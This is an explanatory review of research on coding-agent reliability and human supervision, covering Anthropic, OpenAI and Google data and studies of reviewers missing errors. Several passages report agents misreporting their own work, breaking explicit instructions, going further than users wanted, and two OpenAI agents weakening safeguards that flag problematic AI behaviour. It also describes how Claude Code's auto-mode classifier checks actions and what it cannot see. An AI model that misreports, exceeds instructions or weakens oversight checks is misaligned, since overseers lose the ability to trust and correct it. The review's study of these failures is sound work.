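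In *New Paper*, a blog post on the study's early results, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the choice of measures is partly subjective, but say they settled the list before running any experiments. According to the study's paper, users can also leave out measures they don't need. A shop, for example, might not care whether an agent looks up the order or the policy first, as long as it does both before paying a refund.

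According to the paper, a capable agent is sure to be reliable only when its accuracy is nearly perfect. Below that, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the two 80% agents do. This is a good reason to measure consistency separately, though not to call an agent reliable when it fails consistently.

The blog post also concedes that slower progress may still be fast. If the early trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. Its authors don't expect this because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before, but they had too few generations of models to test that.

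The evidence also comes from only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. It includes no scores for human workers, and an airline's staff might also handle the same awkward request differently from one day to the next. With 26 airline tasks, a single task is worth almost four percentage points of accuracy, so small differences between agents mean little. On GAIA, agents could find the answers in a file on the test machine or in copies of the benchmark online. The Princeton team blocked access to both for the final version of the study.

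Evidence of this kind also goes out of date. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions. They add that the evidence may no longer hold once the model or its tools change. In late November 2026, the newest models on the Princeton dashboard were still GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all from April and May. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA, and the gains on τ-bench were small. The dashboard has no results for the models that ran Andon Labs' online businesses that month, so it can't show whether reliability has continued to lag.

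Rabanser and colleagues think an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time for its remaining failures not to matter. The airline test is far too small to confirm that level of reliability. It runs 26 tasks five times each, and an agent that passed all 130 attempts could still have a failure rate of about 2%.

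## How users supervise Claude Code

In real use, people stop agents halfway and send their work back, which benchmarks such as τ-bench don't allow. Anthropic's February 2026 study of its customers reports how often they do each.

One of the study's two sources is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's API. Anthropic can read each call with the instructions and conversation that led up to it, but it can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same run. If a shop's agent looks up an order, checks the policy and pays a refund, the sample may contain only the policy check, which doesn't show whether the right customer got the money. Long runs also carry more weight because each call has its own chance of being sampled.

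The other source is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow the steps of a session from start to finish. But this is only one product, and people use it overwhelmingly for programming. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to test and review before release, so people may supervise agents differently in law or medicine.

### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Anthropic timed each turn, from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell to about 42 minutes as the number of users doubled.

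Turn length is only a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and a harder task takes longer even if the user trusts the agent no more. Independent data show a similar pattern, however. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes.

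At the time of Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked for permission before each edit or command unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

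Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. New users review each command before it runs, so they can reject a bad one and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic believes users can oversee Claude effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

This is plausible, but the data can't show whether users were watching during the 91% of turns they didn't interrupt. Heavy users may also have differed from other users from the start. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

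Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in summer 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning as it worked. They set limits and agreed on a plan beforehand, split the work into small tasks, and reviewed the result afterwards. Live monitoring may have seemed unnecessary because the tasks were so small.

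One of these developers found that redirecting an agent did not get it back on track, so they would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over. This would count as an interruption in Anthropic's data, although the developer had given up on the run rather than steered it.

### Who stops the run, and why

Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons in samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. These were the most common:

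| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical background it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
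| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as other users, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Asking for clarification also doesn't guarantee that an agent will notice its own mistakes, such as editing the wrong file.

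Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked for clarification. It asked in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code it had written. The two studies cover different users and months. They may also count questions differently, since offering two approaches is not clearly a request for clarification.

Users in *SWE-chat* mostly corrected the agent after it had stopped. They corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted it. Even so, a model that rated each session's success from 0 to 100 gave 87.5% of sessions at least 50.

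In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what users object to in 20,574 sessions, which include an early part of *SWE-chat*. They found 16,118 breakdowns, about 90% of which made extra work for the user or reduced their trust without doing irreversible damage. The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38% of the breakdowns and misreported its own work in 23%. Breakdowns became less frequent over time, but each of these two kinds grew as a share of the total.

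The logs showed a resolution for only 9% of the breakdowns, and in 91% of those cases the user had to ask for the correction. The study could count only problems that a user noticed and complained about.

### What the safeguard figures leave out

Anthropic also used the API sample to estimate how many tool calls had some protection around them.

| Anthropic's estimate | What remains unseen |
|---|---|
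| 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval | Whether the safeguard covered that action, and whether it worked |
| 73% had a human in the loop in some way | Whether the person checked anything, and whether staff reviewed the other 27% later |
| 0.8% were irreversible | How much harm they could do, and whether they were real or part of a test |

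The remaining 99.2% of actions can be undone only if someone notices the mistake in time.

People were also less involved in harder work. They were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The complex tasks probably also have the most steps over which errors can compound. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical on long tasks, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

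Most calls carried little risk, but the riskier groups included retrieving patients' medical records and deploying fixes to live web applications. Several of the riskiest groups looked like security tests. Anthropic cannot tell whether a financial trade in its data was real or simulated, so the sample does not reliably show how much dangerous work agents do.

### From manual approval to an automatic check

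Claude Code's default has since changed. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the automatic mode, with its classifier, as an optional preview. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on individual and team plans began using it by default on 14 August. The February figures on auto-approval therefore describe users who had to opt out of manual approval, which many users now have to opt in to.

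Anthropic made the change partly because users were approving 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests they pay more attention to plans than to individual commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely.

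To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. Testers also became less careful, refusing about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They caught six dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

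The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. A developer whose database was at risk would presumably read the prompt more carefully. The classifier also performs worse when the danger is harder to judge. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, it missed 17%. In most of the missed cases, it detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic says that for people who review every action carefully, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression".

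The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not what the tools return. This makes the classifier harder for a malicious web page to mislead, but limits the errors it can catch. In one incident from Anthropic's log, similar to the refund to the wrong Maria Lopez, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The classifier is designed to block this because the user never named that job. But if the user has authorised an action and the agent has misread the data behind it, the classifier can't check the action against that data.

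Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Much of that increase must come from removing the approval prompts.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counted as finished, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average. The typical number was five for people new to the subject and twelve for experts. The study leaves out non-interactive runs, which make up a substantial share of use and have no user present to answer questions.

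### Whether people notice the errors

Supervision fails if the person checking the work can't recognise a mistake. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 technology-company employees. The participants used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps, or reviewed its work.

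In one task, participants asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

The second study tried different ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the two versions, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

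For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the checklist and linked each item to the evidence for it. Participants who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average, down from 271. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, too small a change to mean much with 12 people. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. When they accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, up from 3.6.

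Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied the same problem in programming. They gave 36 people six Python tasks each and an agent to write the code. Two of the six programs were correct, two had a defect that the supplied checks caught, and two had a defect that the checks missed. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

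Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at least four out of five. Python beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, while advanced Python programmers fixed 57%. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. This counts against Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users may have better instincts for when to intervene, although a study of 36 people is too small to rule out a modest effect.

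People who caught the defects spent nearly twice as long on the task, and a larger share of that time without typing. They may have been reading and thinking, which a record of approvals and interruptions doesn't show. Anthropic's interruption rate could therefore leave out careful supervision as easily as it could include interruptions made out of impatience.

A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Two thirds of the programs were defective, so someone using an agent that is nearly always right would have even less reason to stay alert. Feedback may help, because participants caught 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier programs had performed.

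Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of agents also weakens the skills needed to supervise them. They want agents to pause at points that require real thought, and employers to rotate the people who check the agents' work. Much of their evidence comes from older forms of automation and from studies of chatbots, so it is hard to say how quickly this would happen to programmers.

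### The dispute over a deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes from its February study that models could handle more autonomy than users give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". It points out that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, as though users were gradually giving models more of the autonomy they could already handle. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

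The staff figures are weak evidence, because better models would produce the same result even if users had always given Claude Code the right amount of autonomy. One would also expect steady growth if the product was improving every week and people were bringing it harder work.

Anthropic also cites the gap between the longest turns and Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours. But the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. Its 80% horizon would be roughly 50 to 75 minutes of human work, by the ratio Kwa and colleagues found. An agent working four times as fast as a person would finish such a task in under 20 minutes, and the longest turns in Claude Code already run past that. The many short turns don't show that users are holding back either, since most requests may be small.

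Users may also give agents less autonomy because failures are serious or hard to detect. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 13 of them listed subtle bugs that pass review among their main concerns. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed one developer who reads every line when the code belongs to a larger system, and another who lets the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

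The customers in Vorwerck's article make similar distinctions. An engineer at the software company Gusto uses the automatic mode for most work but checks every tool call by hand on live infrastructure, because a mistake there could be catastrophic. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. His team gives agents such overnight work when a metric shows whether the result is improving, but he checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. How much autonomy these people give an agent seems to depend on how easily they can check its work and how much damage an error would do, much as the step limits did in Pan and colleagues' survey.

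There was probably an overhang in the use of approval prompts. If users approve 97% of prompts and miss most of the dangerous ones, removing the prompts loses little protection and saves a lot of waiting. Anthropic's records of real use also support this. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. But users choose the mode, and some, like the engineer at Gusto, keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make it look worse than it is.

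Anthropic could distinguish between the two explanations by randomly assigning approval settings to consenting users, then counting outages, repairs and hours of review for their code over several weeks. If users with fewer checks did just as well, the extra checks were unnecessary. Anthropic could also copy sessions at the moment a user interrupts, let the copies continue in a sandbox, and have experts judge the results. Frequent success would suggest that users interrupt too early, while frequent failure would suggest that they are right to interrupt.

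Comparing tasks on which the agent is equally reliable would also help separate caution from habit. If users supervise more closely only where errors are serious or hard to see, caution explains their behaviour better. An agent's success rate alone doesn't determine how much supervision it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%.

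## Coding agents inside OpenAI and Google

Anthropic's records of Claude Code show when users stepped in, but seldom whether the finished work was right. OpenAI has tried to measure both among its own researchers, who use coding agents to help build its next models. It published its first figures in *Research acceleration* (2026) on 6 September and a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. Google DeepMind published findings about its own agents in October.

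OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so an agent that completes such tasks only some of the time could meet it. The success rates in the two reports are therefore more informative than the announcement.

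### How OpenAI judged success

Researchers gave their agents whatever they wanted done in their ordinary work, and OpenAI analysed the sessions afterwards. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its data cover most but not all of these people's use of agents.

For the September success rates, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI system that works through a case in steps. It sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and counted only those with evidence of their actual outcome, excluding uncertain ones. OpenAI's graph of success rates omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 different users.

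These estimates are rougher than METR's, which mostly come from timing people as they do the tasks. If the estimates are noisy, some tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band would take only one or two hours, and the success rate for that band will be too high. The estimates also depend on who is doing the task. If the gap METR found between contractors and maintainers applies here, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours could take an outsider 10 to 36 hours.

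Mistakes by the classifier matter most when success is rare. Suppose it misjudges 10% of successes and 10% of failures. A measured success rate of 46% would then correspond to a true rate of 45%, but a measured 13% would correspond to a true rate of only about 4%, because most of the apparent successes would be misclassified failures.

Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes can also change the measured success rate. If a fifth of all tasks had an unclear outcome and agents succeeded in 46% of the rest, the success rate over all tasks could be from 37% to 57%. The true figure would probably be in the lower half of that range, since a researcher who gives up on an agent's work may leave no clear evidence of failure. Some satisfied users also leave no evidence of success, for example when they only wanted a question answered.

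The September report found that success rates generally rose between January and July across several difficulty bands, but that agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on complex tasks. Over the last six months of the data, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band involved at least one intervention.

Some of the tasks in which the researcher intervened might have succeeded anyway, since Anthropic found that some users interrupt to change the requirements or to take the next step themselves. When a task succeeded without an intervention, the researcher may still have spent an hour checking the result. The count also depends on whether a request to fix a mistake is treated as an intervention or as the start of a new task.

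### Success by length and kind of task

The November report compares March with October and counts only successes without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so these rates and the September ones don't form a single trend. In the November figures, unassisted success doubled in the shorter band and nearly tripled in the longer one in seven months. Kinniment and colleagues also found rapid improvement on METR's benchmarks. Even so, agents working alone failed on more than half of the tasks in both of OpenAI's bands.

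Success falls less steeply with length than the half-life model predicts. If tasks in the longer band take twice as long on average, their predicted success rate is the square of the shorter band's rate, which is 21% in October and 5% in March. The measured rates were 35% and 13%. A mix of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern, as would errors in the time estimates. Researchers may also hand over a long task only when it looks especially suitable for an agent.

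Some headlines made the result sound broader than it was by omitting that it covered only delegated tasks. The page title of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) refers to 46% of multi-hour research tasks. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) does specify in its summary that the tasks were delegated. This matters because researchers keep some of the work for themselves. If they delegated half of their tasks of this length, agents would complete 23% of all such tasks alone. In the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote.

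Success also varied widely by kind of work. EconoTimes reports that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in 25% of tasks that involved inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

Task length may explain part of this gap, because checking a training run is probably a shorter job than changing the software that serves a model. The jobs also require different output. The agent monitors a run by reading measurements and reporting on them, but the serving code it writes has to be correct, fast and compatible with the rest of a large system.

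The 79% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often something was wrong. If nine runs in ten were healthy, a program that always reported "no problem" would be right 90% of the time without ever catching a fault. A company that wanted to leave its training runs to an agent would also need to know what share of real faults the agent caught and how many false alarms it raised.

Still, a manager can use a difference between kinds of work to assign engineers to the serving code and leave more of the monitoring to agents.

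OpenAI's researchers have also complained about poor code and faulty analysis. Faulty analysis is probably the more serious problem in research. Bad code often fails a test or crashes, but misreading an experiment produces no error message and can lead a team to drop a good idea or spend weeks on a bad one. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a similar problem from a field report by OpenAI and academic partners. Agents could update and speed up old scientific programs, but much of the work then shifted from writing code to verifying the results.

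Measuring only success on the assigned task also misses side effects. In a separate incident report of 20 October, also covered by EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

### What pushes the rates up or down

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed the tasks they gave agents between March and October, so the success rate could rise or fall even if the agents stayed the same.

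The average success rate would rise if researchers learned what agents are good at and gave them more of that work. The September report found that between January and August researchers used agents more for every category of research work, with especially notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. If the only tasks were monitoring, with 79% success, and serving code, with 25%, monitoring would have to grow from none of the tasks to 39% of them to raise the average from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. A shift that large within one band of task length seems unlikely, so better agents probably account for much of the gain.

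Giving agents more ambitious tasks would lower the rate. OpenAI has the impression, supported by its internal data, that researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. Sorting tasks by how long they would take a human removes some of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. If researchers gave agents only the easy three-hour tasks in March and added difficult ones by October, the agents improved by more than the figures show.

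Impossible tasks also lower the success rate. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that is really a hardware fault, or to reach a speed that the chips can't deliver. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible and counted as failures, an agent with a 46% success rate would have completed 57.5% of the possible tasks. But a classifier that accepts an agent's false report of success on an impossible task would raise the rate.

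Expert users probably raise the unassisted rate. People who build language models know how to describe a task to one, what context it needs and which tasks not to give it. Mink, in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, points to two further benefits that OpenAI's researchers have, early access to models and large budgets for running them. A company with ordinary programmers and a public model should expect a lower rate. But expertise can also reduce the rate, because someone who spots a mistake early will step in and turn a failure, or a slow success, into an assisted success.

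These effects make 46% an unreliable estimate of the agents' success rate on research tasks in general. They cast less doubt on whether the agents improved, since performance rose in both bands and impossible tasks and expert users were presumably present in March too.

METR encountered the selection problem in its studies of software developers, who had some choice over which tasks to include. In a February update, METR (2026) suggests shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more participants comply with the design. OpenAI could also test each new model on a fixed set of old research tasks. This would separate the effect of better agents from that of better delegation, at least until the tasks became too easy.

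### Agent-workdays and research output

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, its agents had run for less total time than its people had worked. The ratio measures only how long the agents ran, though Fortune (2026) presented it as a striking detail of how AI was helping to accelerate OpenAI's research.

OpenAI adds up the running time of all agents and divides it into eight-hour workdays. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 agent-workdays equal 24.8 agent-hours, many of which can overlap. If eight agents each spend three hours on the same bug and one of them fixes it, the company has used 24 agent-hours to get one fix. The ratio could also understate the work done, because agents often work faster than people.

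Spending has the same weakness. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. By October, EconoTimes reports, these figures had reached $2,400 and $23,000. OpenAI says the rise can reflect more expensive models and changes in how models and scaffolds behave, as well as more activity. Spending also rises when an agent takes more steps to fix the same bug.

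In answer to a hypothetical question in the November report, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing, to keep frontier coding agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, six people with agents are then worth at least ten without them, a gain of about 67% per person. If an agent-workday were worth as much as a human workday, 3.1 agent-workdays would make each person with agents worth 4.1 people without them, and the team could justify giving up as much as 76% of its headcount. The comparison is loose, because the researchers didn't have to make the trade and agent use had grown since August, but it suggests that they value an agent-workday at much less than a day of a colleague's time.

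OpenAI also has evidence that bears more directly on results. Its researchers are contributing code faster, and in August 2026 the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level in data going back to January 2025. Codex use rose as well, but OpenAI's computing supply had also grown significantly, which would allow more experiments even without agents.

Events in August also show that a count of experiments can mislead, because the number can hold up, or even rise, while the work a company cares about most is waiting. That month OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its newest class of model, for security reasons. In the week after 7 August, the share of chips allocated to Astra in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Other models received 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the loss, so researchers had evidently found other uses for the chips.

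The clearest practical benefit may be in technical support. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined, apparently without moving to another human-run channel. Agents seem to have taken over this chore, though the figures don't show how many of their answers were right.

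Doing more at one stage of a process may not make the whole process much faster. If writing code takes 30% of a project's time and agents cut that to zero, the project still takes 70% as long as before, which makes it about 1.4 times as fast, however much code the agents write. OpenAI makes the same point about its research, saying that as automation proceeds, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of people's time and become the bottleneck.

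Software shows a similar gap. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) cites work by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on software releases. People may also use agents for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026), in a May survey of technical workers, gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. Building it by hand would have taken much longer, but the speedup may not matter much to the project.

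In the November report, OpenAI lists lines of code and experiments as outputs, along with a capability index called the OpenAI ECI. The index comes closest to the purpose of the research, which is to make better models. But METR (2026) points out in a July note that capability trends lag, because a gain shows up only once a company has the finished model. Crediting agents with a share of the gain also requires estimating how much came from human research and from computing.

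### Google's figures

Google DeepMind reached a more cautious conclusion about its own work. Its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a model it released in October, finds no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, although agents are automating some components while humans remain involved.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited Argon's above-trend score to more computing and organisational investment.

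The 88% is not a failure rate, because it may include changes where a person steered an agent that would have succeeded alone, or wrote part of the code because that was quicker than explaining it. The other 12% also went through human checks. 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Google's safety report as saying that agents write most production code and fix bugs, but people must still review changes before submission.

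It would also be a mistake to subtract the 88% from 100 and compare the remaining 12% with OpenAI's 46%, because the two companies count different things. For example, a hypothetical company gives its agents 100 coding tasks. The agents complete 46 alone and 30 with help, and fail at 24. The company's engineers write another 100 changes themselves.

| Measure | Result in the invented example |
|---|---|
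| Delegated tasks completed without help | 46 of 100 (46%) |
| Successful agent tasks that needed help | 30 of 76 (39%) |
| Completed changes to which a person contributed | 130 of 176 (74%) |

The first row corresponds to OpenAI's November measure and the second to its September finding on interventions. Google's 88% is closest to the third, if Google's count includes changes that engineers wrote themselves. That figure would fall if the engineers delegated more of their work, even if the agents were no more reliable.

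Google's leaders have described its progress in stronger terms than its safety report does. According to 凤凰网, co-founder Sergey Brin said at a round table on Argon that AI development at the company was accelerating, and cited the Flash models released before Gemini 4 as evidence. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the Gemini 4 models' better quality and faster release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*).

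Google released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon, so later progress might explain Kavukcuoglu's view, but it can't explain Brin's because his evidence came from before the safety report. Both accounts could be right if agents made some stages much faster without making the whole process significantly faster. Four models in five weeks are weak evidence either way, because a company can release several versions of similar work close together.

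At both companies, agents do a substantial amount of coding while people still direct the research. Their rates of human help are comparable only if they use the same unit of work and the same definition of help. The trends in their capability indexes are better suited to comparison, because each company can check whether its own trend changed slope after its staff began to rely on agents. Even then, the change could come from more computing, which Google believes partly explains Argon's high score.

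## What happens to agent-written code after it is submitted

OpenAI's success rates don't cover what happens to code after an agent finishes its task. The code still has to pass review, fit with everyone else's changes and work for real users, and each stage can reveal mistakes missed earlier.

Suppose an agent changes a shop's refund program to look customers up by name instead of by customer number. The tests pass because no two customers in the test data share a name. A reviewer who knows the shop might object. If nobody does, the change merges without conflict and works until a second customer named Maria Lopez asks for a refund. Even then, developers will fix it only if somebody traces the missing money back to this change.

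| Stage | Errors it can catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Crashes and wrong results that somebody thought to test for | Untested cases, code that is hard to maintain |
| Human review | Misread requests, duplicated work, poor fit with the project | Faults that are hard to see by reading, anything approved unread |
| Merging | Clashes with colleagues' changes | Faults that clash with nothing |
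| Release | Failures with real data and real users | Rare cases, wrong results that look right |
| Later repair | Faults that users or developers notice | Faults that nobody notices or traces to their cause |

### From passing tests to acceptance

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and it scores an agent's fix by running tests. To find out whether the projects would accept these fixes, METR (2026) hired four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Maintainers decide what goes into a project, and these four reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests, 265 of which had passed the tests. Five models wrote the pull requests, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written what.

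The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although all of them had already been merged. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed the tests. Without it, they accepted between about a third and a half of those changes.

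Maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons: the code was of poor quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards; it broke other code in the project; or it had bugs or didn't solve the reported problem, even though the tests had passed. Where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes failed the tests, Claude Opus 4's often fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then mainly improved that quality.

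METR does not conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the change after the first review. The human changes were also small, about 17 lines on average, and the newest model in the study is more than a year old. OpenAI points out that tests from pull requests can also reject valid fixes, because developers wrote them to check one particular solution. But when METR had maintainers review rejected fixes for 27 problems, they found a valid fix for only one of the problems.

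If an agent scores 60% on a coding benchmark, it may be able to produce a useful first draft for roughly that share of a project's open problems, but the score does not mean it could close that share by itself.

### Pull requests in open-source projects

Agents now submit code to real projects on a large scale. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, examined 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents to projects with more than 100 stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The projects merged 71% of them. The rate was highest for documentation and lowest for attempts to make programs run faster:

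| Kind of change | All five agents | OpenAI Codex | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 84% | 92% | 61% |
| Setup of automatic checks | 79% | 86% | 63% |
| Build setup | 74% | 87% | 50% |
| Bug fixes | 64% | 82% | 42% |
| Performance | 55% | 68% | 27% |

The overall merge rate of 71% depends heavily on Codex, which accounted for 65% of the pull requests. Projects merged 83% of the pull requests from Codex and 51% of the rest. This doesn't prove that Codex wrote better code, because the agents had different users and worked on different projects. A product that opens a pull request only after its user has looked at the code will also have a higher merge rate than one that opens it before starting work.

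The kind of task affects acceptance more consistently. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), an analysis of 7,156 pull requests, found that acceptance rates differed by 29 percentage points between kinds of task, and that no agent was best at all of them. Documentation changes are accepted more often, so a company could raise its merge rate just by giving its agents more documentation to write.

A rejection also doesn't always mean that the agent made a mistake. Ehsani and colleagues read a sample of 600 rejected pull requests, balanced across the five agents. No person had meaningfully engaged with 38% of them before they were closed. Another 23% duplicated work in other pull requests, and some were only experiments, including one titled "testing DO NOT MERGE". Failed tests or builds accounted for 17%, and incorrect or incomplete code for about 6%.

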